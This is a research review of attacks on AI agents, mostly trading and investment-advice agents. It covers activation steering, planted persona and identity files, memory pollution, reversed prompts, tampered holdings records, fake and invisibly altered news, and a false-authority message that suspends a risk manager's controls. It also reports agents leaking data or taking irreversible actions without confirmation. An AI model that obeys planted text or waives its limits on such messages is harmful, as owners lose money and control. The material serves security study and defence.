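Someone who controls a model's internal computations can change its appetite for risk without writing a persona. Zhu and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-9B, one of the models that played the slot machine. Like Lee and colleagues, they looked for a direction to add to the model's activations.

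They first mapped which gambles the model liked. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, with varying probabilities. The model chose between two gambles, and the researchers kept the winner and replaced the loser with a random newcomer. They repeated this 3,000 times. The method assumes that a newcomer wins with probability

liking for the newcomer ÷ (liking for the newcomer + liking for the current gamble).

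If so, the surviving gambles appear in proportion to how strongly the model prefers them, because a gamble that wins more often stays in the comparison longer.

The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict the map of preferences from these activations and used its coefficients as the direction. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer while the model processed the text. A positive multiple should increase risk-taking and a negative one should reduce it.

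It did both on the four choices in the first table. A simpler direction, the difference between the model's activations for words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect. This suggests that a model's representation of risk as a topic differs from whatever drives its choices.

Positive steering along this direction also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 real-life activities, such as gambling on horses, and led it to describe stealing cable television as a relatively minor offence. Steering may therefore change the model's beliefs about danger as well as its willingness to accept it. The main evidence on choices also comes from only four gambles and a model much weaker than current ones.

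An owner could use steering to make an agent more cautious. But a dishonest company hosting an open-weight model could also use it to make a customer's agent take more risks, and the customer could not detect the change by reading the prompt.

### A character the owner chooses

Some agents keep their persona in an ordinary text file. In OpenClaw, a personal agent that became popular in early 2026, the file is called SOUL.md. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the software adds this file to the system prompt at the start of each session and gives it high priority. An owner who writes a bold persona there may not expect all its effects.

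*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares five OpenClaw agents that all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and differed only in this file. Each agent read a misleading forum post during a routine check in the background, then answered its owner's question on the same subject. The posts recommended software with known security flaws, financial services with hidden weaknesses, or academic papers that didn't exist.

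The post misled the bold agent in 61% of cases and the skeptical one in 17%. On the financial questions, when the agents could also search the web, the rates were 92% and 0%, although each seems to rest on only 12 answers. The cheerful agent did almost as badly overall as the bold one, at 58%, so a lack of suspicion seems to matter more than boldness. The persona made the agent easier to deceive, which could lead it to act recklessly even if its appetite for risk stayed the same.

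Other evidence suggests that personas can be fairly superficial. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents identical except for their persona differed greatly in tone and humour but gave largely the same advice. It also cites evidence that models drift back towards their usual assistant character in long conversations. However, the comparisons covered facts and advice, not how much risk the agents took, and the drift may be undone when the persona file is reloaded in full at the start of each session.

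### A character planted by an outsider

An outsider can reach the files that shape an agent's character in several ways. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an add-on the owner installs can write into the agent's standing instructions, where the agent cannot tell the new lines from the owner's. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) considers an attacker whose email leads the agent to save a false memory. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could later edit. Once planted text enters the system prompt, ranking the owner's instructions above a stranger's no longer helps, because the text appears to be the owner's.

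The planted text could also describe the owner, rather than the agent, as a daring investor. An agent trying to serve that owner would then take more risk. Something similar can happen by accident. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, includes cases in which an agent treats a user's past risk-taking as a fixed trait and recommends more risk than the user can now bear.

Direct tests are very scarce. No published experiment from 2026 appears to plant only a risk-seeking character in an agent with tools and measure how its risk-taking changes. In the closest experiment, *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues attacked a live OpenClaw agent connected to email, a payment service in test mode and a computer's files. They planted text in the agent's identity files, which cover its persona, operating rules and owner's profile. In a later session, they made a request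 that could lead to one of 12 harmful actions. Six leaked private data, and the other six were risky and hard to reverse, such as refunding all recent customers or permanently deleting email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Model | Harmful action, nothing planted | Harmful action, attack on identity files | Agent accepted the planted text | Harmful action once the text was in place |
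|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 36.7% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 25.0% | 63.1% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 10.0% | 33.1% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

These agents readily accepted changes to the files that define them, which led to reckless actions. But the results combine all the identity files, so it is unclear how much a changed character contributed. In the one identity attack that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the planted text listed the attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. The agent still recognised that uploading passwords was sensitive, but it believed the owner had approved the destination. The attack therefore worked by giving the agent false permission, without changing its appetite for risk. The researchers also sent their prompts through Telegram,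 a channel owners use to talk to their agents, so the same prompts might succeed less often in a stranger's email.

They also tested several defences. Adding safety principles, such as taking extra care with irreversible steps, to Sonnet 4.5's operating rules cut the success rate of identity attacks from 85% to 49%. A checklist that the agent loaded at the start of the session and consulted before acting cut it to 9%. Telling the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their memory or identity files reduced the share of planted changes they accepted from 87% to 5%, averaged over the four models. This instruction also blocked at least 87% of the harmless updates that the agents had previously accepted.

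## Trading and advice agents given false news, instructions and records

An outsider who can't change a trading agent's character may still be able to change its instructions, the news it reads or its record of what it owns. Tests of these attacks mostly report lost money or changed decisions, and neither shows that an agent took more risk than its owner would accept. Some attacks led agents to take far larger positions, others only reduced returns, and a few increased both risk and profit.

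### A month of simulated trading

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, attacked two kinds of trading agent. A free-form agent decides which tools to use and in what order. A pipeline agent always analyses each stock, then chooses a portfolio, then places its orders. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index. The researchers replayed real prices from October 2025 and used one attack at a time, keeping everything else the same as in a run without an attack. They do not say which language model either agent used.

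One of their measures is the Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with how much that return varies:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a risk-free investment) ÷ volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, roughly their typical distance from the average. Yan and colleagues set the risk-free return to zero when calculating the Sharpe ratio. The ratio can fall because returns fell or because volatility rose, so it can't show by itself whether an attack increased risk. Volatility, maximum drawdown and position concentration are more direct evidence of risk.

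| Agent | What the researchers changed | Return | Volatility | Maximum drawdown | Peak concentration | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Nothing | 7.8% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 39% | 5.7 |
| Free-form | Added true news | 11.6% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 80% | 4.3 |
| Free-form | Added fake news | 5.3% | 18.5% | 4.9% | 77% | 3.2 |
| Free-form | Reversed its instructions | 0.9% | 18.8% | 8.1% | almost 100% | 0.3 |
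| Free-form | Added false trades to its history | 1.9% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 43% | 1.6 |
| Free-form | Hid a holding from it | 9.8% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 63% | 5.3 |
| Pipeline | Nothing | 0.9% | 9.3% | 1.6% | 19% | 2.9 |
| Pipeline | Added fake news | 5.8% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 19% | 6.8 |
| Pipeline | Reversed its instructions | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Pipeline | Added false trades to its history | −0.2% | 6.2% | 1.7% | 15% | −0.2 |
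| Pipeline | Showed it a holding it had sold | −61.0% | 889.6% | 92.0% | 100% | 2.0 |

### Instructions that reverse the agent's signals

Yan and colleagues call one of their attacks prompt injection, but it edits the agent's own prompts, so the attacker must already have access to the system. The edits reversed the prompts' cues about direction and preference so that, roughly, evidence for buying would count as evidence for selling. They changed the free-form agent's single system prompt, which governs everything it does, and two narrower prompts in the pipeline agent, one for judging each share and one for combining the judgements into a portfolio.

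The free-form agent made 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had almost all its money in one stock. Yan and colleagues don't trace how this happened. One plausible explanation is that the agent kept consulting a reversed prompt, found fault with the positions it had just taken and replaced them. The extreme concentration was probably brief, because on average over the month the agent's largest holding was 30% of the portfolio, against 26% in the clean run, and more than half its money was in cash. Risk still rose by most measures, and the drawdown of 8.1% was more than three times the clean run's.

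The pipeline agent did worse only on returns. Its volatility and concentration were slightly lower than in the clean run, and it traded about as often. The fixed stages seem to have limited how far a bad instruction could spread.

The free-form result shows that an agent can become riskier without anyone asking it to take more risk. Nobody asked either agent to make larger bets, so the result provides little evidence of how they would respond to such a request.

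### False records of trades and holdings

The largest loss came from an attack in which the researchers altered the function that returns the number of shares an agent holds. They left the agent's instructions and market data unchanged, and a separate log kept the true share count.

The pipeline agent's record always showed that it still held shares of a certain stock. Each time it rebalanced its holdings to match its plan, it decided to sell some. The sale went through, but the record didn't change, so the agent sold again next time. It could keep selling after its own shares were gone because the simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the record always shows 10 shares and the agent sells 10 each time, every sale after the real shares are gone adds 10 to the number of shares it owes. Each sale also brought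 in cash, so the reported cash balance kept growing.

Share prices rose during the month, which made the borrowed shares more expensive to buy back. The agent lost 61% of the account, and its exposure averaged about 6.5 times the account's value. The risk increased greatly, but nothing suggests that the agent became more willing to take risks. Each sale would have reduced the account's exposure if the record had been true.

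The researchers did the opposite with the free-form agent and always showed it a holding of zero. The agent bought the share, saw a holding of zero and bought more. Its peak concentration rose from 39% to 63%, but the share did well and the agent finished with a higher return than in the clean run, so its balance alone would not have revealed the problem.

A related attack added fake trades to the files where the agents store their history. These entries showed the agent selling what it held and buying something else, with realistic prices and times. Both agents then planned around portfolios they didn't have. Returns fell from 7.8% to 1.9% for the free-form agent and from 1.0% to −0.2% for the pipeline agent, which had a separate clean run for this test. Volatility fell for the free-form agent and barely rose for the pipeline agent, so the attack mostly made them invest poorly.

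The Sharpe ratio is particularly misleading for the pipeline agent that lost 61%. Its ratio was still positive, at 2.0, because the formula uses the ordinary average of the returns. That average can be positive while the account shrinks, as happened with the coin bettor who staked half.

### True news, fake news and false prices

Giving the free-form agent true news raised its volatility from 13.7% to 30.2% and its peak concentration from 39% to 80%. Fake news also increased risk, raising peak concentration about as much but volatility only to 18.5%. The agent seems to have placed large bets on whatever stories it received. Replacing true news with fake news mainly reduced returns, from 11.6% to 5.3%. An owner worried about the size of the agent's bets would have had reason to intervene even without an attack.

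Yan and colleagues say the pipeline agent's 5.8% return under fake news was close to its clean baseline, but that baseline is 0.9% or 1.0% in their other tables. The agent may have had a different baseline in this test, or the fake news may have helped it by chance. The claim that the pipeline resisted fake news is more convincing for risk than for returns, since its average concentration stayed near 13%.

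The researchers also took over the tool that supplies prices. One day it showed that Apple and Microsoft had lost about 60% of their value, and the free-form agent bought $1,900 of their shares. The next day the tool showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything to lock in the gain. On the third day it wrongly treated its nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, but according to their log, that day's input indicated that the agent had kept some shares, so the error may have come from the data. Buying at a large discount and then taking a profit are reasonable responses to the prices the agent received, but a careful human trader would probably have checked such a sudden fall with a second source.

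### Weaknesses of the test

The test covers a single month in which the market rose. The free-form agent's clean return is 150% when annualised, which is unlikely to continue. The published Sharpe ratios also appear to be annualised, and an annualised ratio estimated from one month of data has a standard error of about 3.5. Agents trading in the same market share some of that error, but a fall from 5.7 to 3.2 could still be due to chance.

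Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, which matters because language models can make different choices on identical inputs. The pipeline agent's two clean runs give a rough idea of this variation. Their volatilities were 9.3% and 5.7%, a wider gap than most of the attacks on that agent produced. The smaller differences are therefore weak evidence, but the 61% loss and the rise to 391 trades are too large to dismiss as variation between runs, and the loss has a clear mechanism.

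The simulation also charged no trading fees and let the agents buy and sell at the listed price. This overstates the returns of an agent that makes 391 trades in a month on a $5,000 account, so the reversed instructions would probably cost more in a real market.

### Recommendations based on false risk scores

Some agents recommend investments but leave the decision to a client. *Sell Me This Stock*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that manipulated data led eight models to recommend shares that were too risky for the client in 65–99% of turns. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on an earlier version of the study, which used seven models.

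The researchers replayed 23-turn conversations with ten clients. They gave each of ten shares a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5. A client with low risk tolerance should receive only shares scored 1 or 2, and one with moderate tolerance nothing above 3. Each agent ran through every conversation twice, once with clean data from its tools and once with manipulated data.

The main manipulation reversed the scores, so a score of *r* appeared as 6 − *r*. Amazon's score went from 4 to 2, and Procter & Gamble's from 1 to 5. The researchers also made risky shares look less volatile, added a risky leveraged fund with figures that made it look safe, and placed three false headlines above the real ones.

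One client had debts, wanted steady income and had little tolerance for risk. With clean data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) kept only shares with a risk score of 2 or less and recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. When an attacker manipulated the scores, it applied the same limit but recommended Amazon, 3M and the property company Simon, which all had true scores of 4. A cap on risk gives little protection if the agent gets its risk scores from a source that an outsider can edit.

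The 65–99% range overstates the effect of the attack, because the agents often broke the clients' limits with clean data too. In the earlier version, the rates with clean data ranged from 46% to 78%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 78.3% with clean data to 92.6% under attack. Wu and colleagues say the clean rates were high because the agents had only ten shares to choose from, a single risky share counted against the whole list, and many clients asked for riskier shares than their stated tolerance allowed.

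The first turn gives a clearer comparison because the clients had not yet asked for particular shares. In the lists published by Wu and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 recommended an unsuitable share to one of the ten clients when the data was clean and to all ten when it was manipulated. The average risk score of its recommendations rose by 1.73 points. This is good evidence that the advice became riskier, although no client lost money and no agent placed a trade.

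False headlines alone raised Sonnet's rate of unsuitable advice by only 0.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues report that the headlines significantly changed its recommendations, but this could be ordinary variation between runs. The headlines produced a score of 0.176 on their measure of difference, and rerunning the clean conversations produced 0.174.

In one client's case, false facts also raised the risk tolerance that the agent had stored for the client. By the third turn, Sonnet had recommended Amazon and Simon because of their false scores, and the software had stored both among the client's recent decisions. The agent inferred from this that the client accepted moderate risk and changed the stored tolerance from low to moderate. In the clean conversation, the tolerance stayed low until the client asked for Tesla at turn 12. Manipulating only the current turn's data, with clean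 memory, still produced about 95% of the violations, so this kind of drift was not the main cause of the bad advice.

### Quality scores and attempted repairs

A company that tested these agents with NDCG, the standard score for recommendations, could easily miss the problem. NDCG is higher when the items that experts ranked highly appear near the top of the list. It measures how good the shares are in general, not whether they suit the client. Sonnet scored 0.744 with clean data and 0.723 with manipulated data. When the researchers gave no credit for unsuitable shares, it scored 0.467 with clean data and 0.290 with manipulated data.

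The agents also showed few signs of suspicion. Sonnet noted in about 5 of 230 turns that the risk scale seemed reversed, but it still relied on the other falsified figures. When it mentioned Tesla's false score of 1, it usually described 1 as the highest risk, which let it accept the number without contradicting what it knew about Tesla. Agents like these should normally trust their data because, as Wu and colleagues point out, developers tell them to rely on their tools so that they don't invent facts.

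*Sell Me This Stock* reports several failed repairs:

- Asking the model to check its own answer failed, because the check used the same false data.
- Changing the model's internal activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety, even though those activations distinguished the manipulation from random changes.
- A comparison with what the model had learned in training flagged the manipulation in 99–100% of turns on a leading model, but the advice was no more suitable.

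The last result is the most troubling because it means better detection would not have helped. The agent could ignore the warning, and warnings help only if they change what the agent may recommend. In the earlier version, a separate monitor compared the displayed scores with trusted ones and caught every case of the full attack, but it missed one-point changes, which also made the advice less suitable.

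*Sell Me This Stock* concludes that agents need a suitability check against data they cannot influence. The attacker must not be able to influence that data either, because in these experiments the market data was false even though the agents never altered it.

### False posts that read like ordinary news

Many trading agents read public news and social media, where an attacker may need only an account. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested attacks on an agent that uses GPT-4o-mini (2024) to buy, sell or hold 15 American stocks. An attack succeeded if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did without the attack. False information succeeded in 62% of trials, while planted instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier rules, succeeded in 14%. When the researchers reran the agent 150 times with no attack, its decision never changed, so chance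 can't explain the results.

Two false news reports of about 30 words each, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about accounting fraud, changed the trading agent's decision on all 15 shares every time. The agent's trading policy requires it to use news of such an arrest, whereas an instruction to abandon the policy conflicts with its job.

The gap between 62% and 14% may be smaller against a determined attacker, because the planted instructions were generic and some were aimed at misusing tools that the agent didn't have. The two categories also overlap a little, because one kind of false information was partly an instruction to decide only on selected evidence.

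The agent responded strongly to signs of credibility. When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, though they tested each version only five times on one share. Adding 240 ordinary headlines to the feed didn't make the attack less effective. The agent did check which company a story concerned, as a false story about one company changed its decision on another only 7% of the time.

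These features make the posts hard to filter. Many defences against prompt injection work by detecting instructions to the model, and most of these posts contain none. A filter that blocked urgent reports with named sources would also block real breaking news. The text of a post does not show whether an arrest took place, so a defence needs other evidence, such as a company filing or an independent report. Passing the news through several agents helped in some arrangements but not in others.

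Newer models were not reliably safer. In a smaller test with the strongest attacks, GPT-4o (2024) changed its decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5 (2025) in 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the false item came at the end of the text, labelled as adversarial. When Wang and Saxena put the same item among the ordinary headlines without a label, the attack succeeded 46% of the time. It succeeded in 72% of the unlabelled trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026). Labelling the attacks in a test can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

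An agent can also resist false data because it barely responds to data of any kind. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated cryptocurrency markets with increasing levels of manipulation. Seven scored nearly the same at every level, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fixed strategies that don't adapt to the market. A fixed strategy would protect the agent's owner from false prices, but the agent might also fail to react to a real crash.

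### When a changed decision means more risk

Most of the successful attacks that Wang and Saxena count led the agent to a wrong decision, and many of those decisions reduced risk. For example, an agent that cancels a purchase after a false report of an arrest has been deceived but has avoided exposure. To see the effect on an account, the researchers simulated two months of trading in six stocks by an agent that had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000.

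A sustained campaign of false good news raised the maximum drawdown by 7.9 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points for Apple and Microsoft. The accounts still ended with an average of $1,309 more than without the attack, largely because one share rose sharply, so profit alone would not reveal the added risk. A campaign of false bad news reduced the drawdown by 4.1 points and cost the accounts $309 on average, because the agent sold or stayed out of shares that were rising.

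The good-news campaign pushed the agent to commit about $16,000 at a time, or 160% of its own money. Of the successful attacks in the main test, 95% changed whether the agent bought, sold or held, and only 5% changed the quantity alone. The attacker chose the direction of the trade, but the large stake probably came from the agent's existing habit of betting heavily, and an owner could have reduced it in advance.

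In a test on five shares, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent's risk setting was aggressive and 28% of the time when it was conservative. The conservative setting gave complete protection on the three shares the agent had not planned to buy, but little or none on the two it had planned to buy.

### Headlines altered invisibly

An attacker who controls a real headline can change what a model reads without changing what people see. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tried this in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) on a trading program that combines a price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. The program is simpler than an agent, because the model only identifies the company and judges whether the news is good or bad, and fixed rules then determine the trades.

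One attack replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the model often failed to recognise the company. The other added hidden text claiming that the company was in trouble. Like the false posts, this text contained no instructions. The researchers simulated 14 months of trading in shares of ten large companies. They attacked one share on one day, then repeated this for every day on which each share had news.

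With FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, the program earned 19.2% without an attack. The altered letters reduced this return by 3.7 percentage points on average, and the hidden text reduced it by 3.2 points. Attacking on the worst day reduced the return by 17.7 points, but attacking on the most favourable day raised it by 4.6 points, which suggests that the program was very sensitive to small changes. Comparing these results with the effect of a random, harmless change on one day would show how much of the loss came from the deception.

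Rizvani and colleagues measure lost returns, and their results do not show that the program took more risk. The program could have lost returns by failing to buy when the model missed a company's good news. The reasoning model o3 (2025) was the most resistant to altered letters, with an average change of 0.5 points in either direction, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5.

Invisible changes should be easier to stop than a plainly written false post, because they leave traces in the text. The researchers wrote a small program that defeated their first attack every time by restoring the original letters. An attacker could switch to other lookalike characters, and some common web-scraping tools keep hidden text. Still, software can remove many of these changes before the model reads the headline, without checking whether the news is true.

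## A simulated trading firm with one compromised member

The trading agents in the previous section mostly decided alone. Other systems divide the work among several agents, partly in the hope that the others will catch one agent's mistake. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* by attacking the members of a simulated trading firm one at a time.

### The firm and its attackers

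The firm follows the design in *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Four analysts write reports on prices, company finances, news and social media. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing for buying and the other against. A trader then proposes a decision, and a risk manager reviews it and settles on BUY, SELL or HOLD.

Na and colleagues ran the firm on Bitcoin, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla for the 61 trading days of the first quarter of 2026, for a total of 305 decisions. GPT-4.1 (2025) played the trader and the risk manager, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini played the analysts. The models' training data ends before 2026, so they could not have memorised the prices.

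The study has two kinds of attacker. An outsider can only publish material on the web and hope an analyst reads it. An insider, or someone who has broken in, can change one agent's prompt. Neither can alter the models, the tools or the software that connects the agents.

Each attacker wants a particular decision, the target. The attack success rate is

decisions that changed to the target under attack ÷ decisions that were not already the target without it.

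Without an attack, the firm chose BUY 122 times, HOLD 103 times and SELL 80 times. An attacker who wants it to buy therefore has 183 decisions to change, and one who wants it to sell has 225. The formula leaves out decisions that already matched the attacker's goal, because counting them as successes would credit the attacker with the firm's own choices. For false articles aimed at BUY, including them would raise the success rate from 19% to 51%, assuming the firm still bought on those days.

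| Attack | Member attacked | Attacker | Success, SELL target | Success, BUY target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | News analyst | Outsider | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Instructions hidden in posts | Social media analyst | Outsider | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Persuasive colleague | Researcher | Insider | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Replaced objective | Trader | Insider | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| False authority | Risk manager | Insider | 95.5% | 98.9% |

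The smaller differences in the table mean little, because success rates typically varied by about 7 percentage points between runs when Na and colleagues repeated these attacks on a sample of 50 decisions. They don't report how often the firm changed its decision without an attack, so some of the successes counted in the lower rates may also be ordinary variation.

### Attacks from outside

The outsider tampered with a tenth of the material that one analyst read. The first attack replaced real news articles with invented stories. The second added instructions for the model to the end of real Reddit posts.

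Both attacks seem to have worked mainly where the firm was already close to making the targeted decision. False articles aimed at BUY changed 54.5% of the available decisions on Microsoft but only 4.9% of those on Tesla, which the firm never bought in the clean run and usually sold. Tesla accounts for a third of the available decisions in the BUY-targeted attacks, which lowers the combined rate. An attacker who could choose the asset would do much better than the table suggests.

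Replacing more articles with false ones brought diminishing gains. The success rate for BUY rose from 19.1% to 28.4% with 40% of the articles replaced, but only to 30.6% with 80% replaced. The other reports probably limited one deceived analyst's influence.

The insider's attack on the trader did no better than these, despite needing much more access. It replaced the trader's objective with a contrarian one, so that evidence for buying became a reason to sell. The target was the opposite of the firm's decision without an attack, so days when that decision was HOLD don't count. A similar reversal badly disrupted Yan and colleagues' free-form agent, but no second agent reviewed that agent's orders. Here the risk manager reviewed the trader's proposals and may have rejected the stranger ones. Na and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

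### A persuasive colleague

The researchers in this firm argue for assigned sides even without an attack. The attacker told one of them to argue its side whatever the data showed, to explain away unfavourable evidence, and to use tactics such as appeals to authority and the fear of missing out. The attack changed about half of the available decisions and worked better for buying than for selling, which Na and colleagues attribute to the firm's existing lean towards BUY.

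The debate lasted only one round, so the honest researcher had little chance to respond. The results are averaged over both speaking orders, but no experiment tested whether a longer debate would expose the dishonest side or give it more time to persuade.

Persuasion can also overcome a larger honest group. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three honest agents and one dishonest one discuss exam questions. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and their accuracy fell from 68.9% without the dishonest agent to 25.4% with it. Filtering the messages raised accuracy only to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents to keep their answers under this kind of pressure restored it to 68.8%, although nobody then retrained the attacker to overcome the new defence. The attacker had special training in persuasion, whereas the dishonest researcher in the trading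 firm had only a new prompt. The study also measured accuracy on exam questions rather than risk-taking.

### False authority over the risk manager

The most successful attack placed a message before the risk manager's usual input. The message claimed a senior executive's authority, suspended the normal risk controls and told the manager to favour the target decision. It combined a direct order with false permission, as described in the first section. When the target was BUY, the attack worked 181 times out of 183.

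That rate does not show that risk managers are easier to deceive than traders or analysts, because the risk manager also made the final decision. A corrupted decision at that stage took effect directly, whereas a corrupted analyst report still had to pass through the debate, the trader and the manager. The attack text also differed, since it specified the decision the attacker wanted. Na and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the result to the role itself. Sending the same message to the trader, or adding an honest approver after the risk manager, would help separate these causes.

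The original design had such an approver. In the firm that Xiao and colleagues describe, three agents with different attitudes to risk discuss the trader's plan, and a separate fund manager then adjusts it and approves the trade. A fund manager who trusted the risk team might still have approved the corrupted decision, but an attacker would have had to get past one more agent.

The attack left the manager's system prompt unchanged, but the instructions in it did not protect the manager. An owner who relies on an agent to enforce risk limits has to assume that the right message could persuade the agent to waive them. A limit enforced by ordinary software would not depend on how the agent interpreted the message.

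Real authority can also distort a model's judgement. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on reviewing an incident in a simulated company. A colleague falsely blamed an outside supplier for the incident. The models endorsed the claim in 1.7% of cases when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the true cause when the claim came from that vice-president.

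Some models resisted completely. GPT-5.6 Terra never endorsed the vice-president's claim in 12 attempts, while Grok 4.20 endorsed it in 8 of 12. A follow-up suggests that power over the reviewer mattered more than the job title, but its 48 runs are too few to settle the question. When Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer's conclusion entered the official record, one model made no false attributions in 20 runs. That check worked on a factual question that records could answer, whereas a risk manager who receives a forged exemption needs to check whether the executive really sent it.

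### Four ways to combine reports

To study the firm's structure separately from its roles, Na and colleagues reduced it to three analysts, covering prices, social media and news. They then combined the analysts' work in four ways:

- **Single decision-maker:** one agent reads all three reports and decides.
- **Chain:** the work passes from one agent to the next before the final decision.
- **Peer revision:** each analyst revises its report after reading the other two, and a final agent combines the results.
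- **Vote:** the decision is whatever at least two of the three analysts choose.

The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1 when the attacker compromised one analyst. The replaced objective now affects the price analyst, because this version of the firm has no trader.

| Arrangement | False articles, SELL | False articles, BUY | Hidden instructions, SELL | Hidden instructions, BUY | Replaced objective, SELL | Replaced objective, BUY |
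|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision-maker | 5.6% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 55.7% | 61.6% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 44.8% | 24.0% | 57.8% |
| Peer revision | 1.7% | 14.2% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 7.4% | 45.1% |
| Vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 51.2% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

Voting stopped nearly all the attacks aimed at SELL. Against the outsider's attacks aimed at BUY, it was the worst of the four arrangements.

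After seeing the results, Na and colleagues proposed a score for how much of an attack should survive. The score is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) for an arrangement with *k* extra combining stages, and zero for voting, because the majority should discard a lone bad report. It matches the average ranking of the four arrangements fairly well but predicts individual results poorly, with a correlation of 0.18. The formula relies on every extra stage diluting a false report, but an agent that believes the report may instead repeat it with more confidence. This may have happened with Qwen3-235B (2025), where false articles meant to produce a SELL decision succeeded 29.0% of the time under peer revision, compared with 16.7% with a single decision-maker.

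### When one vote decides

Voting is vulnerable when the honest analysts disagree. Suppose false articles have persuaded the news analyst to vote BUY. If both of the others vote HOLD, the firm holds and the attack fails. If both vote BUY, the firm would have bought anyway, so the decision doesn't count. But if only one votes BUY, the deceived analyst's vote gives BUY a majority. An honest analyst was already voting BUY on 44.6% of the decisions open to attack, which nearly matches the 44.2% success rate for false articles.

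Voting theorists call such a deciding ballot pivotal, and *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies the idea to panels of language models. If each of two honest analysts independently votes BUY with probability *q*, the chance that exactly one of them does so is

2 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

At *q* = 5% this is about 10%, and at *q* = 30% it is 42%. Voting therefore protects the owner well only when the honest analysts rarely favour the attacker's target. This probably explains the contrast between SELL and BUY. In 305 clean decisions, the analysts reached a majority for SELL once and for BUY 11 times, but individual analysts evidently favoured BUY much more often than that.

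Compromising two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7%. Two votes out of three are a majority, so the rate would have been 100% if the attacks had worked on both analysts every time. Replacing two analysts' objectives worked only 12.9% of the time, apparently because the new objective often failed to produce a BUY vote.

A larger panel would make the compromised analyst's vote less likely to decide the outcome. With four honest analysts and one compromised, the chance at *q* = 30% falls from 42% to about 26%. This calculation assumes that the honest analysts judge independently, but analysts who read the same false story may all make the same mistake. Requiring a unanimous vote to buy would also help, since a lone deceived analyst could complete a purchase only if every colleague also favoured it. But requiring a unanimous vote to sell would let one compromised analyst stop the firm from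 selling a falling asset.

### Teams and lone agents

All four team arrangements resisted the attacks better than a single agent that received the same information. The three attacks aimed at BUY succeeded 70% of the time against a lone GPT-4.1 agent and 29–48% of the time against the teams. The difference was smaller with Qwen3-235B, where they succeeded 88% of the time against the lone agent and 60–82% of the time against the teams.

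Other experiments also show that structure matters, but their results differ on which structure is best. Wang and Saxena gave the same false news to three teams built on GPT-4o-mini. The attack changed the decision in 75% of trials with a single agent, 74% with a team that debated as equals, 28% with a chain, and 9% when a separate agent compared three analysts' reports before passing a summary to the trader. In every run, at least one agent's report still contained the false story. In the most resistant team, the trader received a hedged summary and declined to act on it. In the debating team, the analysts came to agree, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation.

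In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that giving opposing views to separate agents can limit the harm from planted posts. They fed GPT-4o-mini agents negative posts about Apple in a replay of November 2021. When 30% of the posts that the agents read were planted, a single agent's return fell by 5.6 percentage points and an ordinary team's by 3.2. The drop was only 0.6 points for a team in which one agent looked for good signs, another looked for bad ones and a third weighed their reports. The test covers one stock in one month, although the three setups ranked similarly with a second small model.

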